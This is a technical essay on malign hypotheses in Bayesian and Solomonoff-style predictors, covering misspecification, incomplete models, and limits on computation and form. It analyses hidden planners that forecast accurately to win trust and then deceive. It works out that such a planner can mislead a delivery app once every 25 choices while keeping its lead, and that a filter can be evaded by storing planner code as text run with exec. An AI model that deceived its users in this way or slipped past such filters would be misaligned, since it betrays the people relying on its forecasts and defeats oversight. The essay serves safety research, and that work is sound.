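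The problem is worse for a system that acts. Leike and Hutter study AIXI, an idealised agent that chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under a universal prior. They construct a universal prior that gives high probability to a world in which any departure from a fixed policy leads to zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as the reward it expects from doing so is not close to zero, even if another policy would earn more. Because it never departs from the policy, it never learns that departing would not have this consequence. They conclude that no theorem can show AIXI's behaviour to be independent of the language used to define its prior. A predictor whose forecasts determine which data it receives is in a similar position, even if nobody thinks of it as an agent.

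A natural choice of language would help. Leike and Hutter concede that some of their languages are unnatural, including one with no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of what makes a language natural. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's thesis, considers requiring that a short program in some reference language can run programs in the chosen one, and also considers requiring the reverse. Both requirements exclude strange languages, but they still depend on which reference language is chosen.

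Xu mentions that the designers could also use this freedom to make the language depend on precise historical details. Agents in other universes would then have to simulate that history to learn which language to aim at, and they would lose the 20 to 30 bits that Xu says they gain from choosing their targets. This works only if the history takes a lot of computation to simulate. It also does nothing about a planner added to a predictor in the designers' own world, because that planner needs no information about other universes.

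LawZero's mixture of English, mathematics and code has short words for wanting, trusting and deceiving because people talk about these things all the time. These words help in modeling human data, and they also shorten the description of a planner that waits for trust. The Kraft bound still holds, but its strength depends on how many bits it takes to describe the wrapper in this mixture. Bengio and colleagues' figure of ten bits is an illustration, not a count made in that language.

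## What goes wrong when the truth is outside the class

The Kraft bound limits the weight of malign hypotheses relative to the good predictors they contain, so it helps only if the class also includes those predictors as separate hypotheses. A designer who narrows the class to exclude planners may remove the predictors as well.

### The closest hypothesis

Suppose a delivery app forecasts which of two jobs a courier will accept. Each job pays a fee and ends in a district where she will pick up her next job. The courier looks two jobs ahead, so she prefers a £5 job that leads to a £6 job (£11 in total) to a £6 job that leads to a £2 job (£8 in total). She takes the job she prefers nine times in ten.

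In 70 per cent of offers, both jobs end in the same district, so the job with the higher fee also gives the better total over two jobs. In the other 30 per cent, the districts differ and the job with the lower fee gives the better total. The courier therefore takes the higher fee in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1, or 66 per cent, of all offers.

The app's class contains only three hypotheses. Each describes a courier who looks one job ahead and takes the higher fee unless she makes a mistake, and they differ only in how often she makes mistakes. The hypotheses start with equal weights. The real courier takes the higher fee in 66 of her first 100 choices.

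| Error rate | Average loss per choice | Excess over the truth | Posterior after 100 choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 bits | 0.76 bits | about one in a billion |
| 30% | 0.93 bits | 0.46 bits | 99.2% |
| 50% | 1.00 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.8% |

The app becomes almost certain that the courier is careless, because its model class can explain her foresight only as error. For every offer, it predicts that she will choose the higher fee with a probability of about 0.7, but the correct probability is 0.9 or 0.1, depending on the districts.

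Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, described this behaviour in general. Under certain conditions, the posterior ends up inside a set he called the asymptotic carrier. When the data are independent draws from one distribution p, the carrier normally consists of the hypotheses closest to p in relative entropy, which is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The reason is the law of large numbers. For two hypotheses h and h′ and n observations,

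(1/n) log [P(data | h) / P(data | h′)] → D(p‖h′) − D(p‖h)

The 30 per cent hypothesis is closer to the truth than the 50 per cent one by 0.07 bits per choice, so its odds double about every 14 choices.

Berk also showed that the carrier can contain several hypotheses and that the posterior need not converge among them. Suppose a learner tosses a fair coin and considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.25 and that it is 0.75. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.75 by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about a hundred, which gives odds of about 3¹⁰⁰ to 1 for one of the two wrong hypotheses. Which of heads and tails is ahead keeps changing, so the learner swings between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other forever.

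*Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that the posterior also concentrates near the closest hypothesis in much larger classes. The theorem requires independent data, enough prior weight near that hypothesis, and a limit on the complexity of the class. Misspecification can then be fairly harmless. For example, a learner who wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still find the right curve through a set of points. But *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) shows with examples that prior weight near the closest hypothesis is not enough by itself for the posterior to concentrate there.

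Human data are rarely independent. A courier learns from yesterday's jobs, and a writer's next sentence depends on the last. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives an example of dependent data, a coin that comes up heads once, then tails twice, then heads four times, then tails eight times, and so on. The learner assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and estimates it from the record. At the end of each long run, it gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that will not appear at all in the next run. Alex Appel (who posts as Diffractor) and Vanessa Kosoy report in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* that the best theorem they found on Bayesian prediction in misspecified problems, by Shalizi, assumes ergodicity. This roughly means that long-run averages settle down, so the theorem does not cover the coin example, where they never do.

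### When the posterior misses the closest hypothesis

Even with independent data, the posterior can move away from the closest hypothesis. Grünwald and van Ommen showed this for an ordinary curve-fitting problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014; shorter version in *Bayesian Analysis*, 2017). In their opening example, the simplest model is a horizontal line, and more complex models add powers of x, up to x⁵⁰. Every model assumes the points scatter around the curve by the same amount at every x.

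The data violate only that last assumption. Each point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is normal noise around zero. On tails, the point is exactly (0, 0). The right curve is therefore y = 0. The simplest model contains this curve and has a substantial share of the prior. The version of that model with half the variance of the noisy points is the closest hypothesis to the true distribution in relative entropy.

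As the data accumulate, however, the posterior shifts to increasingly complex models whose curves are far from y = 0. With 100 points, the averaged curve already predicts badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen trained the same learner on only the noisy points, it did very well, so the points that lie exactly on the right curve caused the problem. In a related test with a single large but finite model, the learner eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

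This can happen because the forecast averages over many curves. Many wavy curves can pass close to zero at x = 0 and disagree elsewhere, so their averaged forecast is narrow at x = 0 and wide at other values. This resembles the real scatter more closely than any single model in the class can. The average therefore has a lower logarithmic loss than the closest hypothesis, an effect that Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. That is fine for a user who cares only about logarithmic loss, but the resulting estimate of the curve is poor.

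Their repair is to weaken the evidence by raising the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior(h | data) ∝ prior(h) × P(data | h)^η

Ordinary Bayesian inference has η = 1, and a learner with η = 0 learns nothing. Grünwald and van Ommen's method sets η from the data. In the example with 100 points, it set η to about 0.4 and predicted well. They say that whether real data cause similar failures needs further study.

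The experiment did not involve planners, but it weakens one argument against them. Bengio and colleagues expect hypotheses with hidden goals to get little weight because they are complex. In the curve-fitting problem, however, the simplest model was also the closest to the truth and started with plenty of weight, but it lost that weight to more complex models.

### If the intended hypothesis is missing

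The argument that malign hypotheses stay in the minority assumes that the class contains a shorter harmless hypothesis that fits equally well. Suppose the delivery app's designer bans models of couriers who look ahead, but the ban misses a program that contains a planner. The planner studies the courier's record, works out that she looks ahead, and forecasts accordingly so that the app will trust it later. Its program is 400 bits longer than the 30 per cent hypothesis, while the banned two-step model would have been only 50 bits longer. The figures below are for a thousand choices and leave out the few bits the planner loses while it studies her.

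| Hypothesis | Extra length | Excess loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 30% errors | 0 bits | 461 bits | 461 bits |
| Two steps (intended) | 50 bits | 0 bits | 50 bits |
| Malign planner | 400 bits | 0 bits | 400 bits |

The hypothesis with the lowest total has the most weight. If the class contains the intended hypothesis, the planner is 350 bits behind it, and more data will not close the gap. If the intended hypothesis is missing, the planner has the lowest total after about 870 choices. After a thousand it is 61 bits ahead, or odds of more than a billion billion to one.

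The planner could also mislead the app much more often than it could against the intended hypothesis, where it can never regain a lead it has lost. Against the one-step hypothesis, each accurate forecast adds 0.46 bits to its lead on average, so about 22 of them make up for a deception that loses ten bits. The planner could therefore mislead the app once in every 25 choices indefinitely and keep its lead. The usual limit on total error doesn't prevent this, because without the truth in the class it guarantees only that the learner will do almost as well as the best remaining hypothesis, which is the planner.

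A learning rate of 0.4 would delay the planner's takeover until about choice 2,170, but it would also reduce the penalty for each deception from ten bits to four.

All of this depends partly on the harmless hypotheses in the class continuing to fall short by a noticeable margin. If the best of them had an excess of only 0.01 bits per choice, the planner would need 40,000 choices to make up for its extra 400 bits. In the simplest laboratory tasks, where small networks predict people about as well as large ones do, it might never make up the difference.

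The class would also have to contain the planner but no harmless version of the planner's predictor. To forecast the courier well, the planner must have a part that learns how she chooses. Deleting the goal and connecting that part directly to the output gives a hypothesis that fits just as well and is probably shorter. If the class always includes these stripped-down versions, they will keep planners in the minority even if the designer never thought of the two-step model.

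Restricting the class could remove the harmless hypothesis and leave the malign one in several ways. A filter that rejects any program it recognises as modelling foresight would reject the stripped-down predictor, which models foresight openly, but might admit a planner that stores the same code as quoted text and runs it with a command like exec. The same could happen in a class built from ready-made components if one component were a capable AI system with its own goals and no goal-free version were available.

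Finally, the planner needs a goal that makes accuracy worthwhile for hundreds of choices, and it must work out that its influence depends on its record. Berk's result and those that followed it show that, with exceptions, the learner will tend towards the closest remaining hypothesis, whether or not that hypothesis is malign. They don't establish how likely these conditions are to hold.

### Hypotheses that leave something open

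Designers may not be able to avoid misspecification. Appel and Kosoy argue that the real world is always outside a practical learner's class, because the world contains the learner itself and perhaps more complex agents. The same problem arises between two agents. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, because that would give him a perfect model of himself.

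A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that learning does not always require simulating the truth. Suppose a learner knows that an unknown function reports either the size of the largest group of points in a network that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group with no connections between its points. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But if the learner can ask about a network of n points that are all connected, the answer will be n in the first case and 1 in the second, which identifies the function. The reply was that such cases are contrived. It seems very unlikely that anyone could specify a class that is feasible to learn and also contains an exact description of the universe.

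Kosoy's alternative is to let a hypothesis describe some features of the data and leave the rest open. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a convex set of probability distributions, which means that the set contains every weighted average of its members. The model is true if the real distribution is in the set. For a single yes-or-no event, a closed set of this kind is a range of probabilities, as *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) points out.

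An incomplete model of the courier might assign a probability of 0.9 to choosing the job with the higher fee when both jobs end in the same district, and allow any probability from 0 to 1 when the districts differ. This model is true of the courier even though it doesn't include looking ahead. Comparing the two addresses is enough to determine when its prediction applies.

Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models that meet some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that is true. The result holds even if an adversary sees the forecasts before choosing everything the true models leave open. It therefore covers some situations in which forecasts affect what they forecast, which an ordinary Bayesian learner handles badly.

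The proof uses an imaginary betting market in which the forecasts are the prices. Suppose the app gives the higher fee a probability of 0.6 when both jobs end in the same district. A gambler who bets according to the incomplete model can buy a 60p ticket that pays £1 if the courier takes the higher fee. If the model is true, each ticket pays 90p on average, so the gambler makes an average profit of 30p. Kosoy shows that the forecaster can always set prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, and that this limits each gambler's total profit. If the price stayed at 60p, this gambler's profit would grow without limit, so the forecasts must move towards 0.9.

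### What partial hypotheses cost

The theorem does not constrain the app's predictions about what the true models leave open. If the app uses a probability of 0.5 in those cases, its average excess loss is 0.16 bits per choice, compared with 0.46 bits for the best one-step hypothesis and none for the two-step model. But the theorem would also allow the app to use 0.99 whenever the districts differ, which would lose about six bits on each of those choices.

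The convergence is also weaker than in ordinary Bayesian prediction. Once a Bayesian learner whose class contains the truth has learned it, its forecasts are reliable at any distance into the future. The guarantee for incomplete models uses a measure of distance that the designer must choose first, and Kosoy informally describes this choice as deciding how far ahead the forecasts need to be reliable. The theorem also gives no time by which the forecasts will be close to the true models, and it doesn't account for the computation they require.

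Appel and Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism extends partial hypotheses from forecasting to decisions. On the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described it as a framework for learning problems in which the truth is outside the class. An infra-Bayesian agent evaluates each course of action by the worst expected result that a hypothesis allows. If the hypothesis is true, the agent's expected result can be no worse than that.

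*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the difference with a bet. There are two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of either answer. Omega, who is good at predicting both the answers and the bettor, picks one of the questions and offers $1.10 for a correct answer against a loss of $1 for a wrong one. A Bayesian who thinks he has an even chance of being right expects to gain 5 cents. But Omega can pick a question he gets wrong unless he is right about both, which has a one in four chance, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. An infra-Bayesian agent has no fixed belief about how Omega picks. She considers the worst case, in which every bet loses money, so she refuses.

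This kind of caution makes an agent do worse when nobody is trying to exploit it. If Omega picked the question by tossing a coin, the cautious agent would give up 5 cents a round. Theorems about such agents therefore use a lower standard of success. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) compares the learner's result with the worst-case value of the true hypothesis, an easier target than the best hypothesis in hindsight. By that standard, an app that knows only how the courier chooses between jobs in the same district has learned all it needs to, even if it never discovers that she looks ahead.

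Updating on evidence is also more complicated. Appel and Kosoy describe an agent who sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". In one possible environment, she earns 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, she earns 0.5 after tails whatever she says, but after heads she earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". She has no probabilities for the two environments. If the coin shows heads, each answer earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, so they look equally good. But before the toss, a plan to say "tails" both times had a worst-case expected value of 0.5, while a plan to name the side that came up had 0.25. To stick to the better plan, she has to remember how much she would have earned after tails in each environment.

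The agent's updated beliefs thus include a record of rewards she never received, and that record depends on what she values. This makes infra-Bayesianism an awkward choice for a system like Scientist AI, whose designers want it to have no goals. Kosoy's earlier forecasting method doesn't need a goal, but it provides no rule for acting on the ranges it leaves open.

### Can a partial hypothesis be malign?

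A partial hypothesis can be malign, because a planner can choose a range of probabilities as easily as a single one. It can also be much shorter than the steering hypothesis for the bread shop, which needed a good predictor to earn the owner's trust. A partial hypothesis can avoid a bad record without a predictor, by leaving every early forecast open and making a claim only when the planner has something to gain.

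A malign hypothesis's influence depends on what the other hypotheses cover. Kosoy notes that some simple kinds of incomplete model reduce to an online learning method called sleeping experts, in which each rule makes forecasts only on some occasions. In a standard version, a rule that makes no forecast keeps its weight, and the learner takes a weighted average of the forecasts from the other rules. Suppose a malign rule has a weight of 2⁻⁷⁰. Its effect is negligible if harmless rules with most of the weight forecast the same event, but if no other rule forecasts the event, the malign rule alone determines the learner's forecast.

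Something similar can happen in infra-Bayesian decisions when the agent has a prior over partial hypotheses. If a hypothesis allows the same worst result for every action, it doesn't affect which action is best, even if it has nearly all the weight. The choice then depends on the hypotheses whose worst results differ between actions. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes a class in which each hypothesis recommends one action in each situation and sets a minimum for its expected outcome, but leaves the results of all other actions open. A planner could use this form to promise a large reward for an action that nobody has tried. If the promise is false, the agent finds out only by taking the action.

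Kosoy's theorem provides one protection that ordinary Bayesian prediction lacks. If a true incomplete model on the list fixes the probability of an event, the forecasts must converge to that value, even if the list also includes malign models. The designer therefore doesn't need a complete model of the courier, only a true model of the choices that matter. But the convergence happens in the long run, so the forecast on any particular day may still be wrong. The theorem also gives no protection for events that no true model on the list covers.

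## Limits on computation

Designers can also restrict a class by limiting the number of steps or the amount of memory each hypothesis may use. A program that needs more is excluded, however short it is and however well it fits the data. The rule is easy to enforce because a computer can run each program and stop it at the limit, without anyone having to interpret the program. It is less clear whether any limit would allow a chess commentator but exclude a planner that searches through forecasts.

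Some theorists penalize slow hypotheses instead of excluding them. In *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) studied a prior that gives weight 2^−ℓ/t to a program of length ℓ that runs for t steps. Each doubling of the running time halves the weight, a penalty of one bit. Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that our universe can have performed about 10¹²⁰ operations since it began, and a program that ran for that many steps would lose only about 400 bits. If the best fast description of human data were thousands of bits longer than this slow program, the slow program would still have more weight. Under a hard limit of 10³⁰ steps, it would have no weight.

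### What a small memory can hold

A strict limit on memory leaves only finite-state machines with few states, which read their input one symbol at a time and store only their current state. The 20-unit networks that predicted people's choices between slot machines are in effect finite-state machines with 320 bits of memory.

Suppose a predictor has to forecast which ferry a passenger will board. She travels among 20 islands connected by one-way ferries and always takes the route with the fewest crossings. If the routes never change, a finite-state machine can store a table listing the right ferry for each combination of current island and destination. The machine does not search for a route, because whoever compiled the table has already done the planning.

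If the ferry company publishes a new map every day, the machine has to read the map first. With 380 ordered pairs of islands, there are 2³⁸⁰ possible maps. Any two maps require different boats on at least one trip, because one has a direct ferry where the other has none. A machine with 320 bits of memory can't tell all the maps apart, so it will sometimes forecast the wrong boat. The passenger doesn't have this problem because she can hold the map in her hand. Her brain is technically a finite-state machine too, but a memory limit high enough to allow a brain would also allow very capable planners.

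A tight memory limit doesn't exclude the steering hypothesis for the bread shop. That hypothesis needs only a few bits, because its test only has to count to seven and its best report was 50 every day. The limit does exclude a planner that can work out a new report when the shop changes, but it also excludes the passenger with a new map.

### Shallow circuits

Depth is the number of steps that must happen one after another, so a limit on depth still allows many steps to happen side by side. Computer scientists study this limit using circuits, which are networks of simple logical gates. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes two classes of circuit whose depth stays fixed as the input grows, while the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Circuits in the class AC⁰ use only "and", "or" and "not" gates. The class TC⁰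 adds gates that turn on when most of their inputs are on, a test that AC⁰ circuits cannot perform for inputs of every length.

Even a shallow circuit can plan a little. To check whether two ferry crossings are enough to get from island A to island B, it tests every island C at once. One layer of "and" gates checks whether boats run from A to C and from C to B, and an "or" gate combines the results for all C. Each repetition doubles the number of crossings covered. With 100 islands, no route needs more than 99 crossings, so seven rounds, or 14 layers, are enough to check every pair of islands. The circuit needs about seven million "and" gates. A person working by hand could check a single trip by starting at A and marking each island as she reached it. She would need to check at most 9,900 ferry routes, but she would have to check them in sequence.

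A fixed number of layers therefore allows only a fixed amount of lookahead. If the number of islands grows without limit, any fixed number of rounds will eventually be too few.

Choosing a forecast is easier than finding a long route. Suppose the class contains a circuit that predicts how many loaves the shop's owner will order after reading a given forecast. If there are a hundred possible forecasts, a planner can run a copy of the circuit for each in parallel and pick the forecast with the largest predicted order. The comparison adds only a few layers. A depth limit that allows prediction of the owner's orders will therefore also allow a planner to steer him, unless the designer sets the limit within a few layers of the minimum needed for prediction.

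A limit on the total number of operations looks more promising against a planner that compares a hundred reports, because that takes a hundred times the work. A planner that compares two reports, 40 and 50, does only twice the work. To exclude it, the designer would have to know to within a factor of two how many operations it takes to predict the owner, and nothing else worth predicting could take more operations than that.

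### Transformers that answer at once

The transformer, the type of network behind current language models, resembles a shallow circuit. It turns each input token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, every position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, then transforms the result independently. Kolaitis and Sengupta explain how researchers replace each of these operations with a small circuit and join the circuits. The averages need majority gates and the number of layers is constant, so the whole network is in TC⁰, assuming the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

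Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe how this limits a transformer that must answer as soon as it has read its input. Such a transformer can't imitate every finite-state machine on inputs of every length, or decide for every map of one-way routes whether one place can be reached from another. Both results depend on standard but unproved conjectures. Nobody has ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, that is, in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

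In a conjuror's cup game, a machine with five states can follow a ball under five cups through any number of swaps. If the conjectures hold, even a large transformer with a fixed number of layers will lose track of the ball in some long enough sequence. A clerk does similar serial work when each answer on a form decides which form to fill in next. If the chain of forms were long enough, one-pass transformers would therefore fail to reproduce some human output.

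These theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, but real inputs are limited in length. The 14-layer circuit handles every map of 100 islands, and doubling the number of islands adds only two layers. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) gives a similar result for a task in which the answers to many small questions feed into larger ones. A transformer of fixed depth can't solve this task in one pass, but one whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input's length can. A network with a few dozen layers may therefore be deep enough for most of the planning that people do in their heads.

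### Transformers that write intermediate steps

Language models often write out intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, and reread it before they answer. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer that writes t steps can imitate t steps of a Turing machine. The difficulty is that a Turing machine can overwrite its tape, whereas a transformer can only add to its text. At each step the transformer therefore records what the machine wrote and which way it moved. To find out what is on the tape at the machine's current position, it does the following:

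1. It adds up all the past moves to work out where the machine is.
2. It finds the last step at which the machine was in the same place.
3. It reads off the symbol that the machine wrote there.

The number of written steps then determines what a transformer can compute. The table combines Merrill and Sabharwal's results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta collect.

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What the transformer can compute |
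|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC⁰ |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can, and some more |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems with polynomial-time solutions |
| Unlimited | Anything a Turing machine can |

Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling numbers inside the network, so they don't show that training would find these solutions. But *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) provides some experimental support. It reports that writing out steps dramatically improved accuracy on serial tasks, especially for networks with few layers. One task was to combine a series of rearrangements, which is the same mathematical problem as the cup game.

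With about n² written steps, a transformer can decide whether a route exists between two points on any map of one-way roads. For a map that takes 1,000 tokens to describe, that is roughly a million steps. Polynomial time covers far more, including any search over a modest list of forecasts whose effects the network can predict. A class of transformers that can write for as long as a person can think would fit human data well, but it could easily contain the steering hypothesis too.

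A designer who wanted to prevent long plans would have to limit both the length of the written text and the number of times the network repeats its layers, because a network can repeat its layers without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) reviews results on such looped transformers. With as many repetitions as a chain of thought has steps, they can carry out every deterministic computation that the chain of thought can, and when that number is only logarithmic, they can do strictly more.

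### Planning inside trained networks

The theorems describe what a network could do with suitable parameters. Researchers have also found signs of planning in networks that ordinary training produced.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) examined how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The researchers replaced parts of the network with a substitute made of units that mostly respond to recognisable concepts, then traced which concepts influenced which words. The first line of the couplet ended in "grab it". Units for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, which it ended with "rabbit". The second line ended in "habit" when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" units, and in "green" when they activated units for "green" instead.

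The interventions matter more than the early activity because they show that the chosen ending shapes the words that lead up to it. But the presence of two candidate endings doesn't show that the model compared their consequences, as a planner would.

The evidence from chess is closer to the definition. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network of the chess program Leela Chess Zero, which can choose a move in a single pass without a separate search. They replaced the network's internal record of one square with the record from a slightly altered position, and measured how much this reduced the probability of the right move. The reduction was unusually large for the square where the player's following move would land. They also trained a simple classifier on the network's internal state, and in positions with a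 single best line of play it predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy.

The classifier alone would show only that the information is present, but the replacement experiment shows that the network uses it. The findings cover selected positions and short sequences of moves, so they don't show that the network searches as widely as a conventional chess program. They do show that a network with a fixed number of layers can usefully look ahead. A model class too shallow to look ahead would probably be much worse at chess.

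### A limit the size of a person

Estimates of the brain's computing power suggest roughly how high a limit on computation would have to be to allow for human thought. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith compared several methods of estimation and judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. He thought it unlikely that more than 10²¹ would be needed. An hour of human thought would take 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations at the lower figure and 3.6 × 10²⁴ at the higher one.

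A limit anywhere in this range excludes programs that simulate a universe until intelligent life evolves. This helps considerably because the agents in such universes were the hardest to rule out by description length. The limit also excludes the benign hypothesis that simulates our own universe from the beginning, but a predictor doesn't need that hypothesis if there are descriptions of people that take less computation.

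A limit on computation that still allows models of people cannot exclude planners that use as much computation as a person, because people are planners. We can see this by turning a model of a person into a malign hypothesis.

1. Some of the data come from a person who thought for an hour about how to get what she wanted.
2. If the class explains the data by simulating her, the limit must allow an hour of her thinking.
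3. Another program runs the same simulation, but tells her who will read the forecast and asks which forecast would serve her best.
4. The program gives her answer as its forecast.

She need not take longer to answer this question than the planning in the data takes, so the program stays within the limit. The program can also build an accurate record first without running longer, because, like the steering hypothesis, it can simulate her only after the trigger. A planner that considers every day whether to deviate would need time for that as well as for building the record, so a tight limit might exclude it.

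The second step can be challenged because predicting a person may take less computation than simulating her. Llama 3.1, the model behind Centaur, has 70 billion parameters and uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token. At Carlsmith's lower figure, that equals about 1/7,000 of a second of brain activity. A limit near this level would exclude a simulated person but still allow Centaur. But Centaur did badly on logical reasoning, where people have to think for longer. A class limited to this much computation would be misspecified for the situations in which people think hardest, including many of the negotiations and deceptions that are most important to predict.

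Limiting computation to a human scale still has advantages. Christiano saw the danger in predictors much weaker than the agents inside their hypotheses. A planner limited to an hour of human thought per forecast may outwit a shop owner, but it has no great advantage over a team of engineers who can spend months testing its forecasts.

A limit on running time also avoids the problem in the delivery app example, where the class contained a malign planner but no harmless version of it. Deleting the goal and the search from a malign program usually makes it faster, so if the malign program is within the limit, its harmless version normally is too. The Kraft bound then still applies.

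### Millions of people and AI systems

Data from millions of people don't raise the limit if each person writes alone, because the class can model them one at a time. But a bank run depends on how people respond to one another, so its customers must be simulated together. Simulating a million customers for an hour would take 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations at Carlsmith's lower figure. If the limit allows this, it also allows a program that uses the same number of operations to simulate a single planner thinking about one forecast for a million hours, or about 114 years.

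The designer could avoid such a high limit by relying on regularities in crowds. Polls, for example, predict elections without simulating any voters. This approach loses some accuracy, especially when a few people's decisions change what everyone else does. Alternatively, the designer could limit the time for each simulated person separately. But applying that limit requires identifying which part of a program is a person, so it also restricts the form of hypotheses.

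Text from present AI systems can take little computation to reproduce. A model of Llama's size that writes 8,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses about 10¹⁵ operations, about as many as one second of human thought at Carlsmith's lower figure. Depth is more of a problem, because published text often contains only the answer, and predicting it may require the same serial steps that the AI system took in its unpublished reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that a transformer that answers at once can't always do this, so a class limited to such transformers would fail to predict some AI-written text even though the total computation was small.

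Future AI systems that work on a problem for weeks would need a higher limit, which the designer would have to set in advance. Zimmermann and Cremers formalize this requirement in *Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, where they show that a sequence of bits is learnable if one can prove that the time needed to generate it stays below some computable function. Estimates of brain activity provide a rough bound of this kind for people, but a designer has no similar estimate for systems that don't exist yet. Each time the designer raises the limit for a new system, malign planners can use the extra computation too.

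### Induction with a cut-off

A limit on running time also makes Solomonoff's method computable in principle. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) defines a learner that considers every program of a fixed length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps or when it runs out of memory. All programs start with equal weight, but simple rules still have an advantage. If the fixed length is 1,000 bits and a rule needs only 100, the other 900 bits can take any value, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs implement the same rule.

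This learner keeps a version of the usual error bound. For any program μ* in the class,

learner's total expected loss ≤ description length of μ* + total expected loss of μ*

The true process may need too much time or memory to be in the class, so the bound compares the learner with efficient predictors instead. If an efficient predictor takes 10,000 bits to describe and its average loss is 0.01 bits per forecast higher than the true process's, the learner's excess loss over a million forecasts is at most 20,000 bits, or 0.02 bits per forecast. Unlike many theorems on misspecified classes, the bound doesn't require independent data. But like the original bound, it limits only the total excess loss, not when the errors occur.

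The exact calculation remains far from feasible. The learner would have to run about 10³⁰¹ programs if each were 1,000 bits long. Filan and colleagues found that their speed prior is also impractical to compute, since no polynomial-time algorithm can do it. A practical system would need an approximation, probably a neural network.

Bushnaq proves a similar bound for Bayesian learning over a network's parameters. In place of description length, the bound uses the share of possible parameter settings that behave almost exactly like a good predictor, so a share of one in 2⁵⁰⁰ counts as 500 bits. He doubts that arbitrary networks have the same inductive biases as a learner over programs. He hoped to prove that transformers with a chain of thought do, because they can imitate a time-limited computer, but he found this harder than he had expected. Any argument about the weight of malign programs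 under a cut-off may therefore not apply to a network used in place of those programs.

### Approximations that never agree

Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. To construct such a sequence, we run the predictor before each symbol and choose whichever symbol it assigns the lower probability. The predictor never gives the actual symbol a probability above one half, even though a simple procedure generates the whole sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) presents Solomonoff's method as an attempt to satisfy two computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalisation of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails.

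Critics of the method argue that its defenders can't combine their replies to two objections, that its predictions depend on the choice of programming language and that nobody can compute a universal prior. Defenders reply to the first that all universal priors almost surely converge as data accumulate, and to the second that computable approximations exist. But each approximation gives zero probability to some computable sequences, and two approximations may rule out different ones. Their forecasts then need not converge, and shared data can even drive them towards complete disagreement.

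Suppose a program that simulates a shopper for an hour just fits under the time limit on one machine. Bushnaq notes that running a program on a different machine can multiply its running time by roughly the logarithm of the number of steps, or about 60 in this case. If two learners use different machines with the same limit, the program might therefore be in one learner's class but not the other's. In a universal class, changing the language lengthens the program by a fixed number of bits, which data can eventually outweigh, but no amount of data can add a program that the limit has excluded.

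Bushnaq's own result weakens this objection. If the second machine has enough extra time and memory to simulate the first, its learner does almost as well as any efficient predictor on the first machine, and the additional loss is at most the length of the simulator. But no pair of fixed limits gives this guarantee in both directions, because the first machine would need still more resources to match the second.

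A designer could force approximations to agree by making them all exclude the same sequences, but this would assume that the world won't produce any of them. That assumption is risky for a predictor whose forecasts people can read, because Putnam's construction only requires someone who learns the forecast and does the opposite. A ferry passenger who reads that she will probably take the direct boat can do this without computing anything.

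## Limits on form

Limiting computation does not separate a model of a schemer from a malign hypothesis, because both can need the same amount of it. A designer can instead restrict what a hypothesis may contain. The simplest plan would be to start with every program, test each one for malign behaviour and discard those that fail.

### No general test for malign programs

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that if some programs have a given property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has the property. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does, such as never printing a negative number. The theorem does not cover properties of the code itself, such as having fewer than a hundred lines.

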